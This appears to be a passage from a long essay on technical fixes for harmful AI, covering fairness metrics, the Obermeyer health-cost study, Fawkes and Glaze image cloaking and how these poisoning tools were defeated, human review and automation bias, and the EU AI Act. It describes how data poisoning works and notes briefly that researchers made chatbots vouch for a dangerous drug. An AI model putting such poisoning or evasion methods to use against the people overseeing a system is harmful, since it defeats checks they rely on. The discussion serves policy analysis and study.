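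Designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition of fairness as its whole meaning. Journalists at ProPublica found that error rates for COMPAS, the commercial risk score, differed by race. Its maker replied that the scores were equally accurate for each group. Both claims can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people each, and 50 people in the first and 20 in the second will be arrested again. In each group, a score flags 80% of those people, and 80% of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. Among people who will not be arrested again, it wrongly flags 20% in the first group (10 of 50) and 5% in the second (4 of 80). When two kinds of equality conflict like this, designers can't use mathematics to decide which matters more.

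A perfect score would end that dispute, since nobody would be wrongly flagged. It would still flag 50 people in one group and 20 in the other, and part of that difference could come from where police make arrests. Selbst and colleagues add that fairness in law is largely about procedure. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a test that looks only at outcomes cannot distinguish them.

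Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting it doesn't suit. Selbst and colleagues describe French-designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers shared generators or paid for electricity. A risk score built for one court can fail in another for similar reasons.

The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and defendants may lie on a questionnaire that asks how many of their friends have been arrested. A county may also adopt a score to release more people, then elect a government that uses it to detain more.

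The last trap, solutionism, is the failure to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. For example, a court that wants to jail fewer people before trial could, without scoring defendants, release everyone charged with a non-violent offence unless there is a strong reason not to.

Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that discussions of "bias" in AI address problems that sociologists have long studied using more specific concepts, and that they should draw on what is known about how society continually reproduces inequality. An engineer can correct for skewed arrest records in this year's training data, but that doesn't change the policing that will produce next year's records.

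All this is good reason to think that a fix can pass its test without removing the harm. It isn't a reason to give up on fixes, and Selbst and colleagues don't ask for that. They call for "constructive reform" of their own field, in which designers would first ask whether a technical solution is appropriate and then work through the other traps. They also encourage researchers who can't work closely with courts or employers to do what they can, even if that only means stating the limits of their results clearly.

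### Whether success silences criticism

The claim that fixes legitimise bad systems is harder to support. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "rhetorical closure" from the sociology of technology for what happens when the people who matter describe a problem as solved and move on. If everyone building risk scores agrees that fairness is a formula, any score that satisfies the formula is fair by definition, and nobody has to ask what happens when courts use it. In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called solving bias in AI a seductive diversion because it draws attention away from whether a given system should be built at all. They pointed out that making face recognition work equally well on everyone also makes it a better tool for mass surveillance.

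Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, trace a similar effect to the way people talk about deep learning. Experts and journalists describe it as magical and beyond explanation, but also as accurate enough to reveal who people really are. The claim that it can't be explained excuses its makers, who can say they couldn't have known what would go wrong, and the claim of accuracy makes its output hard to dispute. Campolo and Crawford stress that this happens when systems succeed by the narrow criteria their creators chose, unlike ordinary hype, which covers up failure. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, build on this idea, describing the language of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility.

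One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a deep network to infer sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The study reported 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. It used only white faces, two genders and two orientations. Wang and Kosinski said they published the result to warn people about a technology that governments and companies might already be using. Campolo and Crawford object that the focus on accuracy drew attention away from whether anyone should judge sexuality from faces. The system is a clear case of one whose correct outputs do harm, since raising its accuracy to 100% would make it more dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality.

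This is limited evidence about legitimacy. Campolo and Crawford document how people talk, quoting many engineers and reporters, but they don't measure whether such talk leads officials to regulate less or buy more. Technical fixes have also sometimes been followed by a system's withdrawal. IBM greatly reduced its error rates for darker-skinned women after the audit by Buolamwini and Gebru. In 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it still gave up general-purpose face recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Whether fixes extend a system's use probably varies from case to case, and critics would need to compare similar organisations with and without the fix to show a general effect.

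Campolo and Crawford's position is also in some tension with the view that technical fixes don't help. They argue that when a system's workings are hidden, people find it hard to know "where or how to make demands for justice". If so, a method that truly explained the system's outputs would be politically useful. They are sceptical of current methods, for reasons similar to those that make heat maps unreliable, and they ask for whom a model is supposed to be interpretable. But these concerns count more against poor explanations, or explanations given to the wrong people, than against explanation itself.

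### McQuillan's case for resistance

McQuillan is more radical, arguing in *Resisting AI* that technical fixes, ethical principles, legal regulation and human oversight all have "little traction" on AI's harms. On his account, organisations sell AI as a solution to social problems, but its use imposes moral judgements on the people it targets and hides the causes of those problems. It suits governments that want to cut spending because it can ration things on a large scale. He says AI isn't fascist and doesn't lead inevitably to fascism, but he worries that its use in a crisis makes it seem normal to sort people into those who deserve help and those who don't. Instead of better models, he wants mutual aid, along with councils of workers and local people with the power to interrupt AI projects.

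McQuillan makes two objections to AI that have different implications for technical fixes. He argues that it is brittle, with failures that hurt people who are already marginalised, and that it rations and excludes people efficiently. Fixes should help if the failures do most of the damage, but they may hurt if efficient exclusion does, and some failures may even protect people whom the system would otherwise have excluded. Both objections can be true of different systems, or of the same one, so nobody can say that fixes are useless in general without checking which harm is larger.

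McQuillan's claim also changes in scope. In places it covers any system that offers statistical optimisation "as a solution to social problems", which would include a fraud detector but arguably not the software that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake. Elsewhere he says that the *net* effect of applied AI is to amplify inequality and injustice. That effect depends on all uses of AI, including scans that catch tumours early and captions that let deaf students follow lectures. Cases such as the no-fly list and NarxCare can't show the net effect, because he chose them for the harm they did.

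His alternative would also require technical work. A people's council that ran an ambulance service might use a network to recognise signs of a heart attack in emergency calls. Its members would want to know whether the network missed heart attacks in callers with strong accents, and would want someone to fix it if it did.

McQuillan could reply that such a council would at least have chosen the objective itself. This is the strongest part of his position. The premise about who chooses is true of objectives more often than of tests. Neither NIST nor Buolamwini and Gebru sold or deployed the algorithms they tested. So outsiders can set a test that the deployer would have preferred to avoid, but they can seldom make the deployer pursue a different objective.

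### A corrected objective

Sometimes the deployer does change the aim. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more help from nurses. The software scored patients by their predicted treatment costs. It didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it worked by that measure.

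But the hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and cost was a poor substitute for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white ones. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The researchers calculated that closing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the software's developer on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

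Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped the patients the software passed over, so the case illustrates the critics' argument well. It also refutes any version of that argument that says engineers can't change an objective. The correction was technical and took a modest amount of work, and the developer cooperated.

Critics can answer that the health system still spent less on sick Black patients and that the programme still had a limited number of places. The 84% came from a test on the developer's records, which doesn't show how many patients received more help. The developer also had little reason to resist, because hospitals already wanted to find the sickest patients and the old target served that aim badly. It would be much harder to persuade a police force or a welfare office to change its aims. The case therefore shows that a fix can correct a badly chosen proxy for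 an aim that people share, but it is weaker evidence about what a fix can do when people dispute the aim.

### Plain errors and partial remedies

Many harms come from mistakes that nobody wants, such as the inclusion of dogs' prescriptions in patients' NarxCare scores. Someone who thinks no software should score patients for drug misuse can still want those prescriptions removed immediately.

It would also be odd to dismiss a remedy because it is partial. A defendant who proves that his score counted two arrests too many may get out of jail, even if the court should never have used the score. Critics usually reply that fixes use up attention and money that could have gone to larger reforms. Whether they are right depends on whose attention is used. An engineer who spends a year making a network more robust would probably not have spent that year on bail reform. But a legislature may return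 to a subject only once in ten years, so if a company persuades it that a new version has solved the problem, it may not take up the larger reform.

Technical work can also help reformers. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe et al., 2020) argues that computing can diagnose a social problem by measuring it precisely, as Obermeyer's team did when it calculated how much sicker Black patients had to be to get the same score. The paper says computing can also force an institution to state its goals explicitly, which gives opponents something specific to challenge. It can show what technology is unable to do, for example by revealing the conflict between definitions of fairness. And it can draw attention to a long-standing injustice when that injustice appears in a new technology.

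Selbst and colleagues would accept some of this, but they warn that writing an aim into code can also freeze it. Once a court has a formula for acceptable risk, people may stop debating what risk means. Abebe's team also sees dangers, including that people who notice an injustice in software will attend only to the software. A measurement changes nothing unless someone with power acts on it, but it still puts reformers in a better position than suspicion alone.

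### Two flawless systems

To see how much of the problem would remain if engineers fixed everything, imagine a system that is never wrong by its own definition, that no attacker can fool, and that gives a true and readable reason for every output. Anyone affected can see the reason for free.

A technical fix could make a car's pedestrian detector reliable enough to recognise a child running out from behind a van, a man in a wheelchair at night and someone carrying a sheet of plywood. The car would then brake in time whenever that is physically possible. The harm at issue is that a car might hit someone, and almost everyone, including the people it detects, agrees on the objective. The fix would remove nearly all of the harm from missed pedestrians. City planners could still argue about whether there should be fewer cars, and people may object if the maker stores pictures of them, but neither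 complaint is a reason to want a worse detector.

Suppose the system detects benefit fraud. A welfare office has 100,000 claimants, who must report any earnings within 14 days or lose three months' payments. Each year, 2,000 of them break the rule. Human inspectors used to catch 200 of these and wrongly accuse 300 others.

| Claimants who lose three months' payments | Inspectors | Flawless system |
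|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 200 | 2,000 |
| Did nothing wrong | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 2,000 |

The system spares 300 innocent people, which is a great improvement and would have helped the people Robodebt accused even more. It also punishes 1,800 more people who broke the rule. One of them might be a woman who earned £60 for a day's cleaning and reported it on the sixteenth day because her child was ill. The explanation she receives gives the date of the work, the date of the report and the rule. It is accurate, so she has no grounds for an appeal. She can dispute only whether a two-day delay should cost her three months' rent, and no explanation of the software can answer that question.

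Someone who thinks the penalty is fair will see the second column as a success, so the use is contested and improving the software can't settle the disagreement. The office chose to look for the 2,000, but it could use the same records to look for people who are entitled to benefits and have never claimed them. A flawless system would then get money to people who needed it.

Two thousand perfectly honest clerks could enforce the same rule with the same result, but AI can still contribute to the harm by letting an office check everyone when it could never have afforded to before. Legislators may have written a harsh penalty on the assumption that inspectors would catch one offender in ten. A rule that was tolerable when enforcement was rare may become cruel when it is complete. In this case, improving the system does extend its reach, as the stronger claim predicts. The pedestrian detector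 also becomes more common as it improves, but that growth is welcome.

The difference between the two cases depends on whether the people affected share the objective, not on the kind of network or how well anyone explains it.

### When a weakness protects people

If a system does harm by working well, the people it targets may benefit from its fragility. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool based on this idea. Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the internet so that its customers could identify strangers. Fawkes lets people add changes too small to notice, called cloaks, to their own photographs before posting them. The cloaks poison the training data, so a face recognition model trained on the altered photographs learns the wrong features.

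Let x be Alice's photograph, x_T a photograph of someone who looks very different, and Φ the list of numbers that a face recognition network computes from a picture. The tool looks for a change δ that solves

minimise distance(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) subject to size(δ) < ρ,

where ρ limits how visible the change may be. To see the effect, suppose the network places faces along a line, with Alice's real face at 0, Bob's at 3 and the stranger's at 10. Cloaking moves Alice's online pictures to 9, and a company stores them there under her name. When a street camera later photographs her, the network places her at 0. The nearest stored face is Bob's, so the system doesn't name Alice.

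Shan and colleagues reported that cloaks prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and 100% of the time in tests against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. If half of the pictures the company had collected were uncloaked, protection could still exceed 80%, but only with a second, decoy identity. They acknowledged that few people control every picture of themselves, because friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too.

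The tool can also move the danger to someone else. In the example, the system names Bob, so police looking for Alice, or for someone who looks like her, may go to Bob instead. He could then be wrongly arrested, as in the known cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), a survey of protective uses of attacks, defines the field as requiring that they not introduce new kinds of harm to society, and it isn't obvious that cloaking meets that condition.

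In any case, the protection didn't last. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that people must choose their cloak before they post a picture, while the company can choose its network afterwards. Fawkes came out in July 2020. MagFace, a face recognition method published by March 2021, defeated Fawkes without having been designed to. A second tool, LowKey, appeared in January 2021 and failed against a network based on an OpenAI model from the same month. In the example, the new network might place Alice's cloaked pictures at 1 instead of 9, so her name would be the closest match again.

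A company that doesn't want to wait can run the public cloaking tool on photographs of celebrities and train a network to treat the original and cloaked versions as the same person. In tests on photographs of 530 celebrities, this defeated the cloaks, and the trainer didn't need to know how the tool worked. The trainer could also detect cloaked pictures almost perfectly. Unlike adversarial training against ordinary attacks, training on cloaked pictures didn't have to reduce accuracy on unaltered ones.

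Alice can't take back a picture that a company has already copied, and her face changes slowly, so her cloak has to work for years. If each year there were a 20% chance that a new network would defeat it, the cloak would have an 11% chance of lasting ten years. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that cloaking can leave people worse off, because some will post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Cloaking also doesn't protect people in pictures that the police take themselves, such as the mug shots used in the search that led to Christopher Gatlin.

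Artists can use Glaze, which Shan and others released in 2023, to make small changes to pictures of their work so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Its makers reported that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time against people who tried to get round it. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues showed that simple steps, such as enlarging the pictures with ordinary software, were enough to make imitation work again. Glaze's makers can release a stronger version, but it won't protect works that someone has already downloaded. Glaze may still be worth using, since the extra effort will deter some people from copying a style.

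People who wear glasses or hats designed to fool a camera can adapt to the network its operator has already chosen, whereas people who cloaked their photographs in the past had to do so before knowing which network would be used. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that this gives the wearer an advantage. Shan and colleagues are less hopeful, because such glasses and hats are conspicuous and, in their view, depend on full knowledge of the network. The advantage also disappears if the operator keeps the video, since a newer network can search it later.

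### Who counts as the attacker

Research on robustness usually calls the person who fools a system the attacker and the person who runs it the defender. By that convention, someone who fools Clearview's face recognition system is an attacker. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that the convention hides a political choice. A protester in a mask and a bank robber in a mask present a face recognition system with the same problem, so a defence that works against one works against both.

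They give other examples of useful attacks. A person could test whether a company had trained a model on her photograph, and perhaps sue if it had. Researchers could probe a secret credit model to discover whether it relied on race. Companies that harden their models against these attacks protect themselves from investigation as well as theft.

Albert, Penney and colleagues also imagine how a contest between protesters and a state might go. Protesters wear masks, so the state improves its software to recognise covered faces. They switch to clothes with computed patterns, and the state trains its networks to resist those. When they try specially printed glasses, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The protesters end up under closer surveillance than at the start. The researchers admit that the story may seem far-fetched, but it shows a real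 weakness in any plan that relies on fragility, because each trick that works gives the stronger side a reason to find a better method.

*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined whether people who work on robustness think about such uses. It analysed the social impact statements in 88 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. In 62 of them, the authors treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for, and in only 11 they clearly did not. In 38, they cast attackers as bad and defenders as good, while 8 rejected that view and the rest took no position. Such statements are weak evidence of what people believe, because the conference had just made them compulsory and 58 of the 88 mostly repeated the paper's conclusions. Albert, Delano and colleagues also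 had to judge what each statement assumed, and they already had a view of their own. Still, the figures suggest that few researchers asked in print whom a robust system would be used against.

This doesn't mean they should leave systems fragile. As one of the NeurIPS papers observed, nobody knows how to make robustness available only to good causes, so a method that protects pedestrians can also help a surveillance state. But fragility doesn't serve only good causes either. The weakness that hides a protester also let researchers make chatbots vouch for a dangerous drug. The people with the most to fear from a welfare office or a police force seldom have the time and skill to compute a perturbation, so for most of them a fragile system just makes more mistakes.

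Albert, Penney and colleagues would put the burden on companies. They want vendors to turn away customers with poor human rights records, to refuse to harden systems against people such as peaceful protesters, and to build products that switch themselves off when someone misuses them. They admit that the spyware industry has shown how hard it is to prevent abuse through voluntary commitments. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues broke the tools that were supposed to let people protect themselves from face recognition, and they say the only hope left is legislation to restrict it.

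## Human review, legal duties and refusal

Legislators can ban a use of AI, put duties on the companies that make the system, or allow the use if a person checks the output. The third option is an attractive compromise because the institution keeps its software and the people affected still get a human decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

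### What happens when a person checks

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and so examine a case less carefully. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice despite other evidence against it.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on automation bias in the journal *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate the likelihood of cancer in 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as practice, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

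| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only five of the 27 specialists were in the most experienced group, so that group's figures are rough. Still, even this group gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

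Police in London made similar mistakes with live face recognition. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched six trials in which the software produced 42 matches. Officers judged 26 of them credible, but only eight turned out to be correct, so, as Green points out, the officers believed the software about three times as often as it deserved. Their review did some good, since they rejected 16 matches. But of the 22 people they went on to stop, 14 were the wrong person. (The other four disappeared into the crowd.)

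People don't always defer, however, and a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often override a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and that they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns a share f of its right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

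e·c > (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of those but overturns 5% of the 900 right ones, she removes 40 errors and adds 45. If the system gets only ten cases wrong and she again corrects 40% of them, she must overturn fewer than four of the 990 right ones to reduce the total number of errors. A more accurate system is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on, and institutions often buy a system precisely because it is more accurate than their staff.

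The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they may not be. A reviewer who can cancel an arrest but can't order one may be worth having even if she sometimes lets a guilty person go.

### When review helps

Review works better when the reviewer has information that the software lacks or has got wrong. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Some scores were wrong because of a software fault, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow those scores. The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records. A police officer who has only a blurred picture and a list of similar faces has much less information to check the software against.

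Making a preliminary judgement before seeing the software's answer also helps the reviewer. Green cites experiments in which this improved the results. A radiologist, for example, would rate the mammogram first, then look at the software's suggestion and have to think about any difference between the two. This takes longer, so a hospital that bought the software to save time may be tempted to skip it.

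Other common measures have a weaker record. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Permission to override the system doesn't help people who can't tell when they should. In some studies, explanations made people trust the software more even when it was wrong.

Green therefore wants agencies to test people and software together before adopting a system. Testing only the software's accuracy can't show whether its users will notice its mistakes. Developers would first run experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, then with the judges or social workers who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would track overrides and check them for racial disparities.

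### How review can protect a bad system

Green also argues that oversight rules can make flawed systems look legitimate. When critics consider a system inaccurate or unfair, an agency can settle the dispute by promising that a person will make the final decision, even though nobody has fixed the system. If the system then makes an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

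Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, so it required a written list of warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's worries still apply.

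Operators can be blamed when a system fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false face recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said that face recognition had not failed, although he had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives did make serious mistakes, but Green points out that the chief and the vendors, not the detectives, chose the system.

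These cases are good evidence that institutions use human review as a defence, but weaker evidence that review leads to more use of bad systems, because nobody knows how many agencies would have dropped their software if they couldn't promise review. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. A hospital may therefore do better with radiologists and software together than with radiologists alone, even if the radiologists are poor at catching the software's errors.

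Better review wouldn't answer every objection. At the imaginary welfare office with the flawless fraud detector, a careful reviewer would confirm that the woman had reported her earnings late, and she would still lose her payments. Green thinks excellent review could even make such a system harder to oppose. He proposes instead that an agency publish its reasons for wanting an algorithm, with evidence that any planned review works, and wait for public approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure since 2018, requiring city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology. Under such procedures, governments decide whether to use a system before deciding how to supervise it, but elected councillors can still approve a system that most voters like and a minority fears.

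### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Three of the Act's articles deal with opacity, human review and fragility.

| Article | What the maker must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
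| 13, transparency | Make the system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and supply instructions that state its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | The information goes to the organisation, not to the person it is judging |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it | A system that people can override may still have reviewers who miss its errors |
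| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and keep it up throughout the system's life | The article gives no minimum figure |

Article 15 mentions adversarial examples by name. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 15*, defines them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Makers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such inputs and to poisoning. The European Commission's non-binding online summary, also titled *Article 15*, adds that the measures should suit the system's risks and context.

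It is hard to say what would satisfy this duty. The best network on RobustBench withstands attack on about 74% of small images, but the Act doesn't specify whether that is enough. It also doesn't specify which attack or perturbation budget to use, leaving such details largely to technical standards. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal and technical shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards. The duty could still be useful before anyone agrees on a threshold, because a maker that has never tried an adaptive attack on its own system would find it hard to argue that its measures were appropriate.

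The Act is stricter about face recognition. Under Article 14, two trained people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can exempt the police. Article 26 also forbids a decision with a harmful legal effect on someone if it is based solely on a match from recorded pictures. That would address arrests based on a match alone, but it might not have helped Christopher Gatlin. The police also had the guard's choice from the line-up, and even bad evidence can meet the requirement for something besides the match.

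In many high-risk uses, Article 86 gives a person who receives a harmful decision a separate right to ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could expose a wrong entry in her file. But the organisation can't tell her why the network gave her a low score if it doesn't know.

The Act also doesn't cover some of the cases that led people to call for such a law. Its definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, which are due to incorporate the Act's requirements later, so Article 15 doesn't directly protect a driver whose car misreads a stop sign.

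### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before the first were due to start.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
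| AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. This makes some sense, since a company can't easily prove that its system is robust enough before anyone has said how to measure robustness. But in the meantime, people who face these systems go without the protection.

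Some will wait much longer, because systems already in use before the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting these duties, with no final deadline, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, such as welfare offices, makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

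### Advice from NIST

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), NIST's main document on these attacks in the United States, defines terms and classifies attacks and defences. It has no legal force, and it does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use.

The cautions from Vassilev and colleagues would still be useful to an official deciding whether to believe a vendor. The researchers name only adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences that have proved resilient against adversarial examples, and all three reduce accuracy or require more computing power. Making a system more robust can also make it less fair, so a police force that buys a hardened face recognition system should measure its error rates for each demographic group again. The alternative of detecting altered inputs is, in theory,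 as hard as classifying them correctly.

Vassilev and colleagues also warn against relying on tests. Developers often evaluate defences with different assumptions and methods, so their results are hard to compare. According to one theoretical result, if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing because it can make attacks harder. But they tell organisations that delegate high-stakes decisions to models to consider other precautions too, such as designing an agent on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

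Their examples of real attacks include fraud against ID.me, a service that checks faces for US government agencies. In the second half of 2020, ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, with tricks such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Prosecutors said that a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A benefits agency that prepared only for computed perturbations would not have caught his disguises.

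The report covers only deliberate attacks, so an agency could follow all of its advice and still wrongly accuse people because of bad records.

### Banning a use

A ban can prevent harm that a system does when it works correctly. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited some systems regardless of their accuracy. These include systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, and systems that infer a person's sexual orientation from biometric data, like the one Wang and Kosinski built from dating photographs.

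Other prohibitions have gaps. Police may not use software to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Adding one more source of information may take a system outside the ban, the same kind of evasion Green found in rules on automated decisions. The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has exceptions, such as finding kidnapping victims. Using face recognition to search recorded pictures, which led police to arrest Gatlin, is classed as high-risk but not prohibited.

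From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks these bans if it sells a system meant to make such images. It also breaks them if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them, such as filters or training the model to refuse. The European Union expects those measures to account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. An image generator's legality may therefore depend partly on how easily users can defeat its safeguards, so a company would need technical fixes to comply.

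### Workers' and people's councils

McQuillan (2019) doubts that either human review or legislation will be enough. In the talk *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, he said that a human in the loop would be absorbed by the "self-interested institution-in-the-loop". A caseworker who overrides too many scores, for example, may have to answer to a manager who bought the software to cut costs. Green's evidence about reviewers fits this worry, but Green thinks it would be unwise to reject all algorithms and wants public bodies to decide which ones to use, whereas McQuillan wants people outside those bodies to build power of their own.

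His councils would put people from marginalised groups at the centre of decisions about AI. Before anyone tried to solve a problem, they would ask why an institution had defined it that way. A council looking at the benefit-fraud system might ask why the office searches for fraud rather than unclaimed benefits, a priority that a ban on fraud-detection software would leave in place.

McQuillan takes the Lucas Plan as a precedent. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, drew up a plan to use their skills for socially useful products such as kidney machines, but management rejected it. In the interview *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (Hendrix, 2025), McQuillan says the plan failed because carrying it out also needed political power. He acknowledges that readers criticised his book for not giving a detailed plan, and replies that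 he meant to describe a general pattern that could include trade unions or disability movements.

That flexibility makes the proposal harder to assess than a ban, which has a text, a start date and someone to enforce it. McQuillan doesn't say who would sit on a council, how it would settle disagreements, or what would happen if the institution ignored it. Workers have some power because they can refuse to build or run a system. Benefit claimants have much less, because they rely on the benefits office to pay their rent and can't go on strike against it.

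### Objections to refusal

Refusing a system means losing its benefits. If the welfare office turns down the flawless detector, its inspectors will go on accusing 300 innocent people a year. Those accusations count against refusal unless the office also improves its inspections. Refusing a system that helps cars avoid pedestrians would do much more harm.

An institution barred from using an AI tool may also switch to a worse method. Police without face recognition may rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make many mistakes, and an office barred from using AI can still use a crude formula like Robodebt's. An institution may also ask another to use the banned tool on its behalf. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that police in Austin and San Francisco, which had restricted face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A city can close that loophole by also banning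 its police from using the results of such searches. To stop them from using worse methods instead, it needs rules about evidence, such as a requirement to corroborate any identification, whether it comes from software or a witness.

The hardest problem is who should decide. McQuillan mentions parents and other residents in Chandler, Arizona, who blocked Waymo's self-driving vans. One mother, whose child a van had nearly hit, complained that nobody had asked residents whether they wanted to take part in a test. Her complaint was fair, but others also had a stake, including blind residents who might want a self-driving car and anyone a careless human driver might hit. A council of the street's residents would probably leave out some of them.

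An elected legislature represents more people, but its majority can override the few whom a rule harms most, as when most voters support a harsh penalty for benefit claimants. A veto would protect the claimants, but it would also let them block a rule that the rest of the public had voted for. Without a ban or a council, the institution that wants to use the system currently makes the decision in most cases.
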